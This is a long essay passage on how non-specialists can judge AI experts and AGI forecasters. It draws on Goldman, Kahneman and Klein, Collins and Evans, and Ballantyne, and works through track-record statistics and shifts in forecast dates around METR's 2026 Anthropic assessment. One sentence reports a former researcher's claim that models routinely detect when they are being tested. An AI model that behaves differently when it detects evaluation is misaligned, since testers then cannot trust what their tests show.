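### Publishing without gatekeepers

Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Coxon all built their reputations on work that had not been peer-reviewed. Kokotajlo posted his 2021 forecast on a public forum, Aschenbrenner published his essays on his own website, and Coxon used social media. A journal might have taken a year to review any of these texts and would probably have rejected most of them, because they concern events that have not happened and don't follow the methods of any discipline.

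Without gatekeepers, people read good work they would otherwise have missed, but mistakes also get through. The *AI 2027* timelines model had a curve that ran to infinity, and it reached a large audience before any outside specialist had gone through the code. But the physicist who exposed the problem was also an outsider who published his critique on a blog, and a journal that rejected the forecast might well have rejected his critique too.

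Readers can check a long argument even if no editor has. Coxon's posts gave them much less to check, because he made general claims about what AI would soon be able to do and what his colleagues believed. His readers mostly had to decide whether to trust him.

### The former employer's name

Kokotajlo's career shows how much an employer's name can matter. Anyone could read his 2021 forecast for free, but hardly any journalists mentioned it until he left OpenAI in protest three years later. By then some of it had come true, which was a good reason to take him more seriously, but most of the early coverage was about his resignation and introduced him as an OpenAI insider.

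Having worked at OpenAI or Anthropic is some evidence of expertise, because both companies choose from many strong applicants and their staff see models that outsiders can't. But the companies hire people for particular skills, and a reader who sees "former Anthropic researcher" cannot tell whether the person trained models, tested them for dangers or wrote policy papers, or how long they worked there. Fortune's headline refers to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but the article gives three years as his total at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he had been at Anthropic for four months.

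Courts distinguish between witnesses of fact, who may report only what they saw or heard, and expert witnesses, who may also give opinions. Coxon was a good witness of fact on both the fear of AI among people who build it and the behaviour of the models. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed that fear, and one of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Coxon as saying that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of the work.

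Whether AI will kill everyone by 2030 is a matter of opinion, and experience in pretraining does little to settle it. Coxon seems to have understood the limits of his position. The headline on Mills's article called him a whistleblower even though he had rejected the label, saying that he had only repeated in public what researchers say in private. He also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

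Resigning makes a warning look more sincere, but no better informed. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could say he no longer gained from raising the company's value. However, he still owned a stake in OpenAI.

### Demand for someone to speak

News organisations need a person to interview within hours of a big story. Coxon was available, spoke plainly and had just given up a valuable job. A survey of 2,778 researchers doesn't give an interviewer like Anderson Cooper someone to question, and a forecast that gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039 is hard to put in a headline.

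Elected officials also depend on other people's knowledge. Solender quotes a senior Democrat on a congressional committee who thought it "would be a waste" to have staff members study AI at length when a special committee could "do that work for me". A politician who reasons like this has to choose whom to rely on, usually without knowing enough to tell a good source from a bad one.

Companies called expert networks charge clients, often investment funds, to talk with people who know an industry from the inside. In *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, Hoffman (2026) quotes the head of GLG, one of these networks, describing "anybody who knows anything about AI" as in high demand among investors. The demand has attracted impostors, some of whom use fake video or let a chatbot answer for them. The networks have responded with extra screening, identity checks and questions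 designed to trip up an AI avatar.

The impostors show that the title of AI expert is now valuable enough for some people to claim it falsely, but not how often this happens. An identity check catches only those who lie about who they are or where they worked. It can confirm that a caller worked at Google, but a former employee may still know very little about the question a client is paying to ask.

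### Short courses and programmes

People can now enter the field through training that lasts weeks or months. Coxon went from energy trader to AI researcher in half a year through OpenAI's residency. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs part-time AI safety courses that last a few weeks, with set readings and discussion groups. MATS, a research programme, pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months.

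These programmes probably supply the field with staff and contacts more than they create public authorities. Of the five people in the table, only Coxon entered through something similar, and reporters focused much more on his employers than on his residency. Students on a course also share a reading list and often an outlook, so ten graduates who agree may provide little more evidence than one.

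How much a person can learn in a few weeks depends on who teaches them. Muehlhauser suspected that a brief study of AI in the 1960s would have left him as optimistic as the people he talked to. A short course today could have the same weakness if its reading list leaves out the best critics.

### Endorsement by other newcomers

Coxon's account had fewer than a hundred followers, but his post spread because people with large followings shared it within minutes. One was Kokotajlo, who had himself been unknown to most of the public until 2024. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon that night, and Dario Amodei later said he agreed with him more than he disagreed.

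Most professions recognise competence through endorsement by colleagues, and some of these endorsers knew the subject well, but they were not independent judges of Coxon. Kokotajlo had urged him towards resigning, so he was publicising an event he had helped to bring about. Hubinger already held the views Coxon expressed. Their support could be sincere and still look like several separate confirmations, when it came from one circle of people who had discussed the same arguments.

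The timing of an endorsement also matters. Joe Benton, another of Coxon's olympiad teammates, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 with a similar warning. His job was closer to the subject than Coxon's, but it was Coxon's post, a few weeks later, that reached Congress. By then, METR had reported that OpenAI's hacking incident that summer was worse than people first understood, and the public may have been more willing to listen.

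### Claiming to know people who do not exist

The public may not be able to correct the media's choice of experts, because many people overestimate what they know about AI. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (October 2026) includes a survey of 5,403 American adults. The Harvard researchers who ran it showed respondents a list of supposedly influential people in AI, some of whom they had invented. IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that 53% of men said they recognised the fictitious executives. Men were also more confident than women about their knowledge of AI, although the gap in actual knowledge was much smaller.

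With so much false recognition, a poll of who is well known in AI would be hard to interpret. Suppose 70% of men say they recognise a real executive, and men who don't know a name claim to recognise it 53% of the time. If x is the share who actually recognise the executive, then x + 0.53(1 − x) = 0.70, so x is about 36%. Roughly half of the men who said they recognised the executive would be bluffing or mistaken.

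In an earlier survey, reported in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters whether they had heard of ten real technology companies and an invented one called Moros. Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros. Many also admitted that they didn't know real companies, with just 47% saying they had heard of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Men were 25.5 percentage points more likely than women to say they had heard of the chip maker Nvidia. Bluffing probably explains little of that gap, because so few people claimed to know Moros.

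The surveys differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. An ordinary personal name can seem familiar because respondents have met someone with a similar one, whereas "Moros" resembles no well-known company. In the second survey, respondents could also show that they didn't know a name just by leaving a box unticked. False recognition therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask, and the 53% figure doesn't measure the share of men who bluff about AI in general.

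Both surveys are about audiences, so neither shows that AI commentators bluff. The Harvard report's one finding about commentators is that journalists quote men as AI experts well beyond men's share of the field, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Упевненість не допомагає. Чоловіки частіше переоцінюють свої знання про ШІ* (2026). Journalists might be choosing people who sound confident, or they might be calling the heads of companies, most of whom are men. The quotation counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

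### Does attention reward alarm?

Critics of the new authorities argue that the media pick out the most alarming people. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeated the estimates of the chance of extinction that followed Coxon's resignation (10%, 20%, 30%) and seldom asked for evidence. He calls such warnings "criti-hype", criticism of a technology that also advertises its power. He thinks they distract the public from present harms such as copyright theft and biased systems.

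Jones is right that interviewers should have asked Coxon harder questions, and his complaint about evidence echoes Philip Ball's. His suspicion of round numbers is less convincing, because someone who is very unsure should say "about 10%"; 11.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has. He also overstates his case in writing that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. By then, AI companies had published measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research, although these are disputed and show far less than AI improving itself without people. His article first appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's harms, so he too had a cause to promote.

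The media can mislead the public about what researchers think even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose 1,000 researchers each estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their average is 5%, but ten of them think it is 50% or more. Those ten have the strongest reason to resign and warn the public, and journalists have the strongest reason to interview them. Viewers would then hear estimates at least ten times the average, with no way of knowing what the other 990 think.

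Tetlock's research also supports the critics, since the political experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate than obscure ones. He didn't study AI forecasts, but AI commentators face similar pressures, because a broadcaster gains more from a vivid, confident guest than from one who gives a forty-year range for when AGI will arrive.

But alarming predictions don't persuade everyone. The senior Democrat who spoke to Solender thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia praised Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. People who confidently dismiss AI have also received plenty of attention over the years, so the media may reward confidence in either direction more than alarm.

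### The case for newcomers

Defenders of the newcomers reply that long experience in older fields taught people little about today's leading models. The methods behind these models are recent, and much of what a researcher learned about AI in 2010 has little bearing on them. Yann LeCun badly underestimated language models despite having won a Turing Award, and the AI Digest's mostly junior volunteers forecast results on the FrontierMath test much better than LEAP's experts did.

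Some newcomers were also right early. In 2021 Kokotajlo described a near future that resembled the real one more closely than most specialists' forecasts did, and Aschenbrenner took rapid growth seriously when many commentators thought AI had stalled. Both men wrote their forecasts down before the events, which makes them some evidence of skill, but that evidence is weaker than it seems because people have forgotten the newcomers who were wrong. LessWrong and similar sites hold thousands of speculative posts about AI, and at least one was likely to turn out well by chance alone. Readers went back to Kokotajlo's post partly because its forecast had turned out well.

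The defence also works better for some subjects than for others. A clever newcomer can learn in a few months how scaling laws work, what METR's time horizons measure and where the main forecasting models disagree. Predicting how quickly hospitals, armies or electricity companies will adopt AI requires older knowledge that still applies. Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he knew much less about their job than about the technology.

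### Fast learning and fast recognition

Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because defenders are discussing how quickly people can learn this subject, while critics are discussing how quickly they can gain recognition. Defenders are mostly right that people can learn it quickly. Brundage became a serious AI policy researcher within a few years of leaving energy policy, and Coxon was doing advanced work on pretraining within three years of entering the field. But critics are also mostly right that people can gain recognition much faster than anyone could learn the subject.

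Between 7 and 9 September, Coxon went from fewer than a hundred followers to an audience of more than 100 million. He learned nothing more about AI in those two days, so the change in his authority could not have come from a change in his competence. Recognition can also come long after the work. Yudkowsky spent more than twenty years on the dangers of AI before most journalists noticed him, and Kokotajlo's best-known early forecast took almost three years to reach a wide readership.

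The speed of someone's rise is therefore a poor guide to their knowledge. Coxon became famous overnight, but he had done three years of technical work, which people overlook when they dismiss him for his sudden fame. Hinton's fifty years in research are a weak reason to trust his dates, because he spent little of that time on forecasting. A broadcaster could have helped viewers more by calling Coxon "a researcher who spent three years training AI models" instead of an "AI expert". Viewers could then have given weight to his account of what the models do, and asked what else he knew before accepting his predicted date for the end of the world.

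## How an outsider can judge who is an expert

A student choosing a career or an official drafting a law may hear one AI researcher predict AGI by 2028 and another predict it after 2045. Most people can't judge the technical arguments, so they have to judge the researchers. Plato described the same difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), asks how a novice could, without becoming an expert, have good reasons to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other.

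Goldman uses "expert" in two senses. In the strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. Many AGI forecasters are experts in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet tell which of them, if any, is an expert in the strong sense on when AGI will arrive.

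### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman considers five things that a novice could examine:

- the experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- ratings and credentials from people qualified to judge experts
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but she can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more. He warns against trusting quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. In the 2025 dispute over the *AI 2027* timelines model, a reader with no mathematics could see that titotal named specific errors and that the forecasters conceded several. This was good evidence that he understood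 the model, but not that he knew when AGI would arrive. Arguments about the date seldom produce a clear winner, because a sceptic can always list things that AI can't do and an optimist can always reply that the list has shrunk since last year.

Goldman uses probabilities to show that agreement among experts is valuable only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. She believes that a researcher, Xavier, would predict it 60% of the time if it were coming and 30% of the time if it were not. His prediction doubles the odds, raising her probability to 67%. If Yasmin is equally reliable and independently reaches the same view, the odds double again and the probability rises to 80%.

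Now suppose that Yasmin reads Xavier's posts and repeats his predictions 80% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If H is the claim that AGI will arrive by 2030, the combined evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

Here X and Y stand for Xavier's and Yasmin's predictions. The first bracket is 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the second is 0.8/0.8 = 1. Yasmin's agreement adds no evidence, so the reader's probability stays at 67%, and it would stay there even if a thousand more followers like her agreed.

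People who forecast AGI often read the same posts, look at the same METR graphs and know one another. Their agreement can still be evidence. Goldman says a second opinion adds evidence if the person giving it could have caught a mistake in the first. Someone who reran the *AI 2027* code with her own inputs and still expected AGI soon would add more than someone who only shared the link. Outsiders seldom know which of these happened, so they can't rely on the number of forecasters who agree. A few independent forecasters may provide more evidence than a large group that follows one leader.

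Goldman considers credentials another form of agreement. A medical board certifies a doctor when she has mastered the methods and facts that its members consider fundamental. AGI forecasters have no agreed methods, so their credentials certify other skills, such as machine-learning research or election forecasting. Even an established profession can certify people without good reason. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental-health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

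The fourth source, interests, can help when an outsider is able to compare people who have a stake with people who don't. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This comparison is harder for AGI because so few informed people have no stake. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, since a novice who consults a second member of the field will get the same bias. For example, researchers competing for money and attention might all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

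Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has of who is an expert. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether one happens. A novice can therefore recognise an expert astronomer by her past predictions without learning astronomy. Goldman adds that once novices have verified a few experts, they can give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

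Predicting when AGI will arrive is like predicting the first eclipse ever, because no one has an earlier success to point to. Outsiders therefore have no verified expert whose students and friends they could also trust. People might not agree that AGI had arrived, as the dispute over Huang's and Brockman's announcements in September 2026 showed. Outsiders can only judge forecasters by their records on smaller questions, such as test scores.

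A novice could try to settle the question herself instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them a large advantage. That is clearly true of brain surgery but less true of AGI timelines. Some influential timeline models use little more than school mathematics, and a careful amateur can find serious mistakes in them, though making a better forecast is much harder.

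### When experience produces good judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain why long experience makes some people's intuitions trustworthy but only makes other people confident. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions immediately, without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of his judgements, but results from the training school showed that they were almost worthless. The two psychologists expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

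Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and people must be able to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Outcomes need not be certain, since good poker players learn to find favourable bets even though they lose many of them. But Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political events and the future prices of individual shares were close to unpredictable, so no amount of experience would help anyone forecast them.

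AI forecasts differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Forecast | Are the surroundings regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance after a larger training run | Largely, because of scaling laws | Yes, within weeks or months |
| Test scores a year ahead | Partly, but progress sped up in 2024 | Clear, but takes a year |
| An AI company's revenue a year ahead | Partly | Clear, but takes a year |
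| AI's effect on jobs over ten years | Probably not very | Slow and open to dispute |
| The date of AGI | Nobody knows | None until it arrives |

Only forecasts of training results clearly meet both conditions, and staff at AI companies get most of the practice. That experience could make them overconfident about AGI. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. Kahneman was especially concerned about professionals who get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term judgements, then use the same knowledge for long-term ones. A researcher who has correctly predicted the results of ten training runs may feel equally sure of her forecast for 2030, although she has never been tested on a forecast like that.

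Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Similarly, an AI executive who predicts rapid progress may attract investment that helps bring it about, and he may then credit the result entirely to his foresight.

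The two conditions apply to intuition, so failing to meet them counts more against an intuitive date than against one from an explicit calculation. When clues are weak, simple formulas often predict better than people because formulas use the clues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. But those formulas relied on many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. Forecasters who model AGI have no past cases of AGI, and conditions are changing quickly. Their formulas are consistent, but nobody can check them against past outcomes, as a bank can check a formula that predicts which borrowers will repay.

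A forecaster's confidence is weak evidence of expertise. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor or repetitive. Someone who has read twenty posts based on the same METR graph may feel that she has seen twenty pieces of evidence. Experts who get clear feedback are more likely to know where their competence ends. Klein noted that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their specialty and refer people to someone who knows more.

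### Building AI and talking about it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it, while those with interactional expertise can only discuss the work competently with the people who do it. People usually gain interactional expertise by spending years among practitioners, because a field's papers leave out much of what its members know.

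Harry Collins had spent more than three decades among scientists, mostly physicists searching for gravitational waves, by the time of Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine other researchers read both sets of answers without names. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. He and Evans have developed this kind of test into a research method called the Imitation Game, which Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* describes as a way to study groups with different experience.

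A journalist or policy researcher who has spent years talking to AI developers may therefore understand their work well, and it is a weak objection that she has never trained a model. But fluency is weaker evidence of expertise on AGI dates than on gravitational waves. Physicists test their shared beliefs against measurements, so someone who has learned to talk like them has probably picked up many truths, while someone who has learned to talk like AGI forecasters may also have picked up the group's mistakes. Fluency has also become easy to fake, as the expert networks found when impostors used chatbots to answer questions.

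Collins and Evans also defend experts who have no certificates. They discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose land received radioactive fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. The farmers knew things about their sheep and hills that the government's scientists did not. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because the farmers were experts, and only a small group with special experience had their knowledge. By the same reasoning, a hospital administrator who has installed new software for twenty years is an expert on one part of the AGI question, how fast hospitals would use AGI.

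One objection to all such distinctions is that people can be sure who the experts were only after a dispute is over. Collins and Evans call this the "expert's regress" and reply that politicians have to decide before scientists agree. AGI is an extreme case, since the event that would settle the dispute is also what governments want to prepare for.

### Trespassing on a subject that belongs to nobody

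Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons, then used his fame to promote huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and counts people as experts in a field if they have enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

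By this definition, nobody is an expert on the whole question of when AGI will arrive. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it well takes evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs involves geology, climate science and the study of fossils. An AGI forecaster might need to know about machine learning, chip manufacturing, electricity supply, economic growth and the human brain, and also how to turn uncertain evidence into probabilities. A machine-learning researcher who assumes that investment will keep growing is trespassing on another field, as is an economist who assumes that AI will improve slowly, and superforecasters trespass on both fields. Trespassing is therefore a poor reason to trust one AGI forecaster less than another, because they all do it.

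Ballantyne examines three defences that trespassers could offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks these seldom work. The first two are especially weak for AGI, where each field's experts clearly know something that the others need, and informed people still disagree.

The third defence is more plausible, and superforecasters rely on it. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired air guns at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, so a general principle can help with a new task. But Ballantyne notes that people often fail to transfer skills between fields and wrongly believe they have succeeded. Even those who succeed need the new field's evidence.

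Ballantyne recommends either learning the other fields or giving confident answers only to narrower questions. Forecasters can also make their claims conditional. An AI researcher could say, "If spending on computing keeps growing at this rate, I expect AI to automate most coding by 2029," and leave the spending forecast to people who study investment. Outsiders should trust this kind of statement more than a date given without conditions, because they can see which part rests on the speaker's own knowledge.

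The economics blogger Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he takes Ballantyne to be telling people to stay within their own fields and asks who gets to define the boundaries. This is a good question about AGI, since any group that claimed the subject could dismiss its critics as trespassers. But Ballantyne doesn't object to people investigating other fields, only to their holding confident opinions before they are competent. Levy and Varley are more lenient. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that trespassers are justified more often than most philosophers think, provided that they have relevant skills and evidence and know when and to whom to defer. Even an outsider who doesn't understand the code can notice that kind of care, as when titotal had Lifland check his critique.

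### Acting without a field of experts

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive. He listed the questions involved and the disciplines each required, from neuroscience to economic history, and found no job or credential that covered them all. He particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. Those companies would know part of the answer, but forecasting is a different activity from building things. He also doubted that the subject would fit into a university department, because he thought it was more like predicting who will win an election than like political science.

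Karnofsky gave his own estimates anyway: more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He sympathised with readers who thought this sounded like a story that clever people were telling themselves, and he agreed that the discussion was too small and insular. But he rejected the conclusion that everyone should wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had reached a consensus, for three reasons:

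- Transformative AI might arrive before a consensus did. He compared the situation to early 2020, when good information about COVID-19 existed but institutions were slow to respond to something unfamiliar.
- Publicising the claim was the best way to find its flaws. If the people who could refute it thought it too silly to discuss, they would start to engage only when others took it seriously.
- Someone who ignores every idea without a consensus behind it will never be among the first to act on an important one.

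The argument about time is strong, but it supports preparation more than belief in any particular date. The argument about publicity has held up fairly well, since critics found a serious error in Bio Anchors, one of Karnofsky's main sources, though the error made his dates too late rather than too early. The last argument is weaker because it would apply equally to many fringe ideas that turn out to be wrong. Karnofsky limits it to people who have investigated as far as they reasonably can and found no other flaw. Most outsiders haven't done this and can't, so they still face Goldman's problem of deciding whose investigation to trust.

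The following year, two readers tried to check Karnofsky's work for a contest for constructive criticism. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Grilo and Holm (2022) judged his forecasts reasonable but complained that he had not clearly defined transformative AI or explained how much weight he gave each source. Six of his nine sources came from Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, as he had disclosed. Only three of the nine gave probabilities the reviewers could compare with his.

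When Grilo and Holm fitted curves to those three reports, they got probabilities of 11% to 42% for transformative AI by 2060, all below Karnofsky's 50%. They thought he could justify the difference by giving more weight to the reports with earlier dates. Their own weights were 65% for Bio Anchors, 30% for a survey of AI researchers and 5% for a report based on how long people had already been trying to build AGI. The narrower a report's spread of dates, the more weight they gave it. Favoring the most confident report in this way is questionable, especially as Bio Anchors turned out to have understated its uncertainty.

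The review also shows how people can rely on credentials instead of examining the arguments. Grilo and Holm listed the jobs of the people who had reviewed Open Philanthropy's reports, called these reviewers "seemingly credible", and said they had not analysed what the reviewers wrote. One of them was Marius Hobbhahn, the critic of Bio Anchors' fixed inputs, but a reader who saw only his name on the list might have taken it as an endorsement. The list for another report included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became a famous AGI forecaster, so not all the reviewers were distant from the people they were reviewing.

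Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, now thinks he trusted the wrong people about AI. At a conference in 2015 he met several people who thought AI could soon transform the world, and he wrote an article for Vox that treated their concern as a distraction from fighting poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls this a clear mistake. He credits the believers with being open to the idea that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously. He doesn't credit them with one correct forecast, because they disagreed about the dangers then and still do.

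Matthews blames two of his old habits. He assumed that if AI mattered so much, universities, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he disliked any argument that relied on imagining the future. He now gives more trust to the people who were worried about AI over a decade ago, which he calls a "blunt heuristic". His change of mind is a good reason to listen to these people, but a much weaker reason to adopt their dates. The heuristic is blunt partly because he judges the group by members who became influential, such as Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and partly because being open to speculation is no guide to whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2045. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, whose speculation often went badly wrong. He also works for Open Philanthropy, since renamed, which has funded work on AI risk for years.

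### How long a track record has to be

Track records look like the most objective way to choose between forecasters, but it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Suppose a mediocre forecaster is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and a good one about 70%. An outsider wants a test that a 60% forecaster would pass by luck only 5% of the time and a 70% forecaster would pass 80% of the time. The number of independent questions she needs is approximately

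n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With 140 questions, the pass mark would be 94 right answers. The mediocre forecaster would average 84 and the good one 98.

This assumes that the outsider is comparing one person with a known standard of 60%. To compare two forecasters whose accuracy she doesn't know, she would need each to have answered about 280 questions. If each answers only 20, the worse forecaster ties or wins about 30% of the time. The 2022 persuasion tournament had produced only four results on AI test scores by 2025.

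AI questions are also correlated, which raises the number of questions needed. Suppose they come in groups of ten, and a forecaster who is right about one question in a group is more likely to be right about the others. If the correlation within each group is ρ and the groups are independent, she needs 1 + 9ρ times as many questions as she would if they were all independent.

| Correlation within each group of ten | Questions needed |
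|---|---|
| 0 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 270 |
| 0.3 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 770 |

At 50 questions a year, a correlation of 0.3 would lengthen the record needed from about three years to more than ten. The problem is worse if every question is correlated with every other, for instance because they all depend on whether AI progress speeds up. Any number of such questions provides at most as much evidence as 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of only 0.01, that limit is 100, which is below the roughly 150 needed, so no number of questions would be enough.

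Scores that use stated probabilities, such as the Brier score, can sometimes distinguish good forecasters from bad ones sooner than counts of right answers can. But outsiders still have to compare people on the same questions, because anyone can be right 90% of the time by choosing easy ones.

### Checks an outsider can make

None of these checks requires technical knowledge of AI, and a person can make most of them in an afternoon.

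- Ask what the forecaster means by AGI, and what probability she gives to it arriving by a stated date. A precise answer makes her forecast testable but no more likely to be right, since it costs nothing to say "37% by 2030".
- Look for forecasts that she wrote down before the events, and count the misses as well as the hits. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, examines the record of a prominent critic of AI, having earlier checked well-known futurists and found both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong. Checking the reasoning helps when there are too few results to judge by, but it takes more knowledge than counting.
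- Find out where she got her view, and whether the people who agree with her got theirs from the same place. Private conversations leave no trace, however, so forecasters may be less independent than they look.
- Separate what she has seen or done herself from what she infers. Confidentiality agreements may stop her from describing her best evidence, however.
- See how she treats her ablest critics. It is a good sign if she states their arguments fairly and has corrected mistakes in public. But a polite person can be wrong, and a rude one can be right.
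- Ask which parts of the question she doesn't know enough to answer, and whom she relies on for those. A forecaster who claims to understand chips, economics, politics and the brain equally well is probably overconfident. A clever one can learn to sound modest, though, so it is worth checking whether her stated doubts actually widen her range of dates.

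## When forecasters change their minds together: November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures AI's time horizons, published its staff's findings from eleven weeks at Anthropic. Within three weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their dates for superhuman AI earlier, at least one by more than two years. They may all have learned the same thing from the same evidence, but they may also have followed one another. If they did, a reader who counts each new date as a separate opinion will be much too confident.

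### The AI Futures Project's dates before November

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecast dates since releasing *AI 2027* in April 2025, moving them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

| Period | Forecast | Old median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 to April 2025 | Kokotajlo: runaway AI progress ("intelligence explosion") | 2027 | 2028 |
| April to May 2025 | Lifland's time-horizon model: superhuman coder | 2027 | 2029 |
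| April to December 2025 | Kokotajlo: AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April to August 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| August to November 2026 | Kokotajlo: SAR | End of 2028 | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only dates in the same row are comparable.

Kokotajlo had begun to push his forecast later before the scenario came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* reports that the 80% range from Lifland's time-horizon model moved from 2025–2039 in April 2025 to 2026–2052 a month later. People outside the group also moved their forecasts later. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates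 from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, lowered his probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 in August 2025, because the year had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible.

Some newspapers exaggerated the December 2025 delay in the group's forecast by comparing its old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo and colleagues had tried to prevent this confusion by adding a note to the scenario's website that November.

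In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why they turned back towards earlier dates. New models had kept up with METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second cut removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of the shift came from his impression of a single model.

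### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October. They also studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

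They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that merges many tests into one scale.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
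| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

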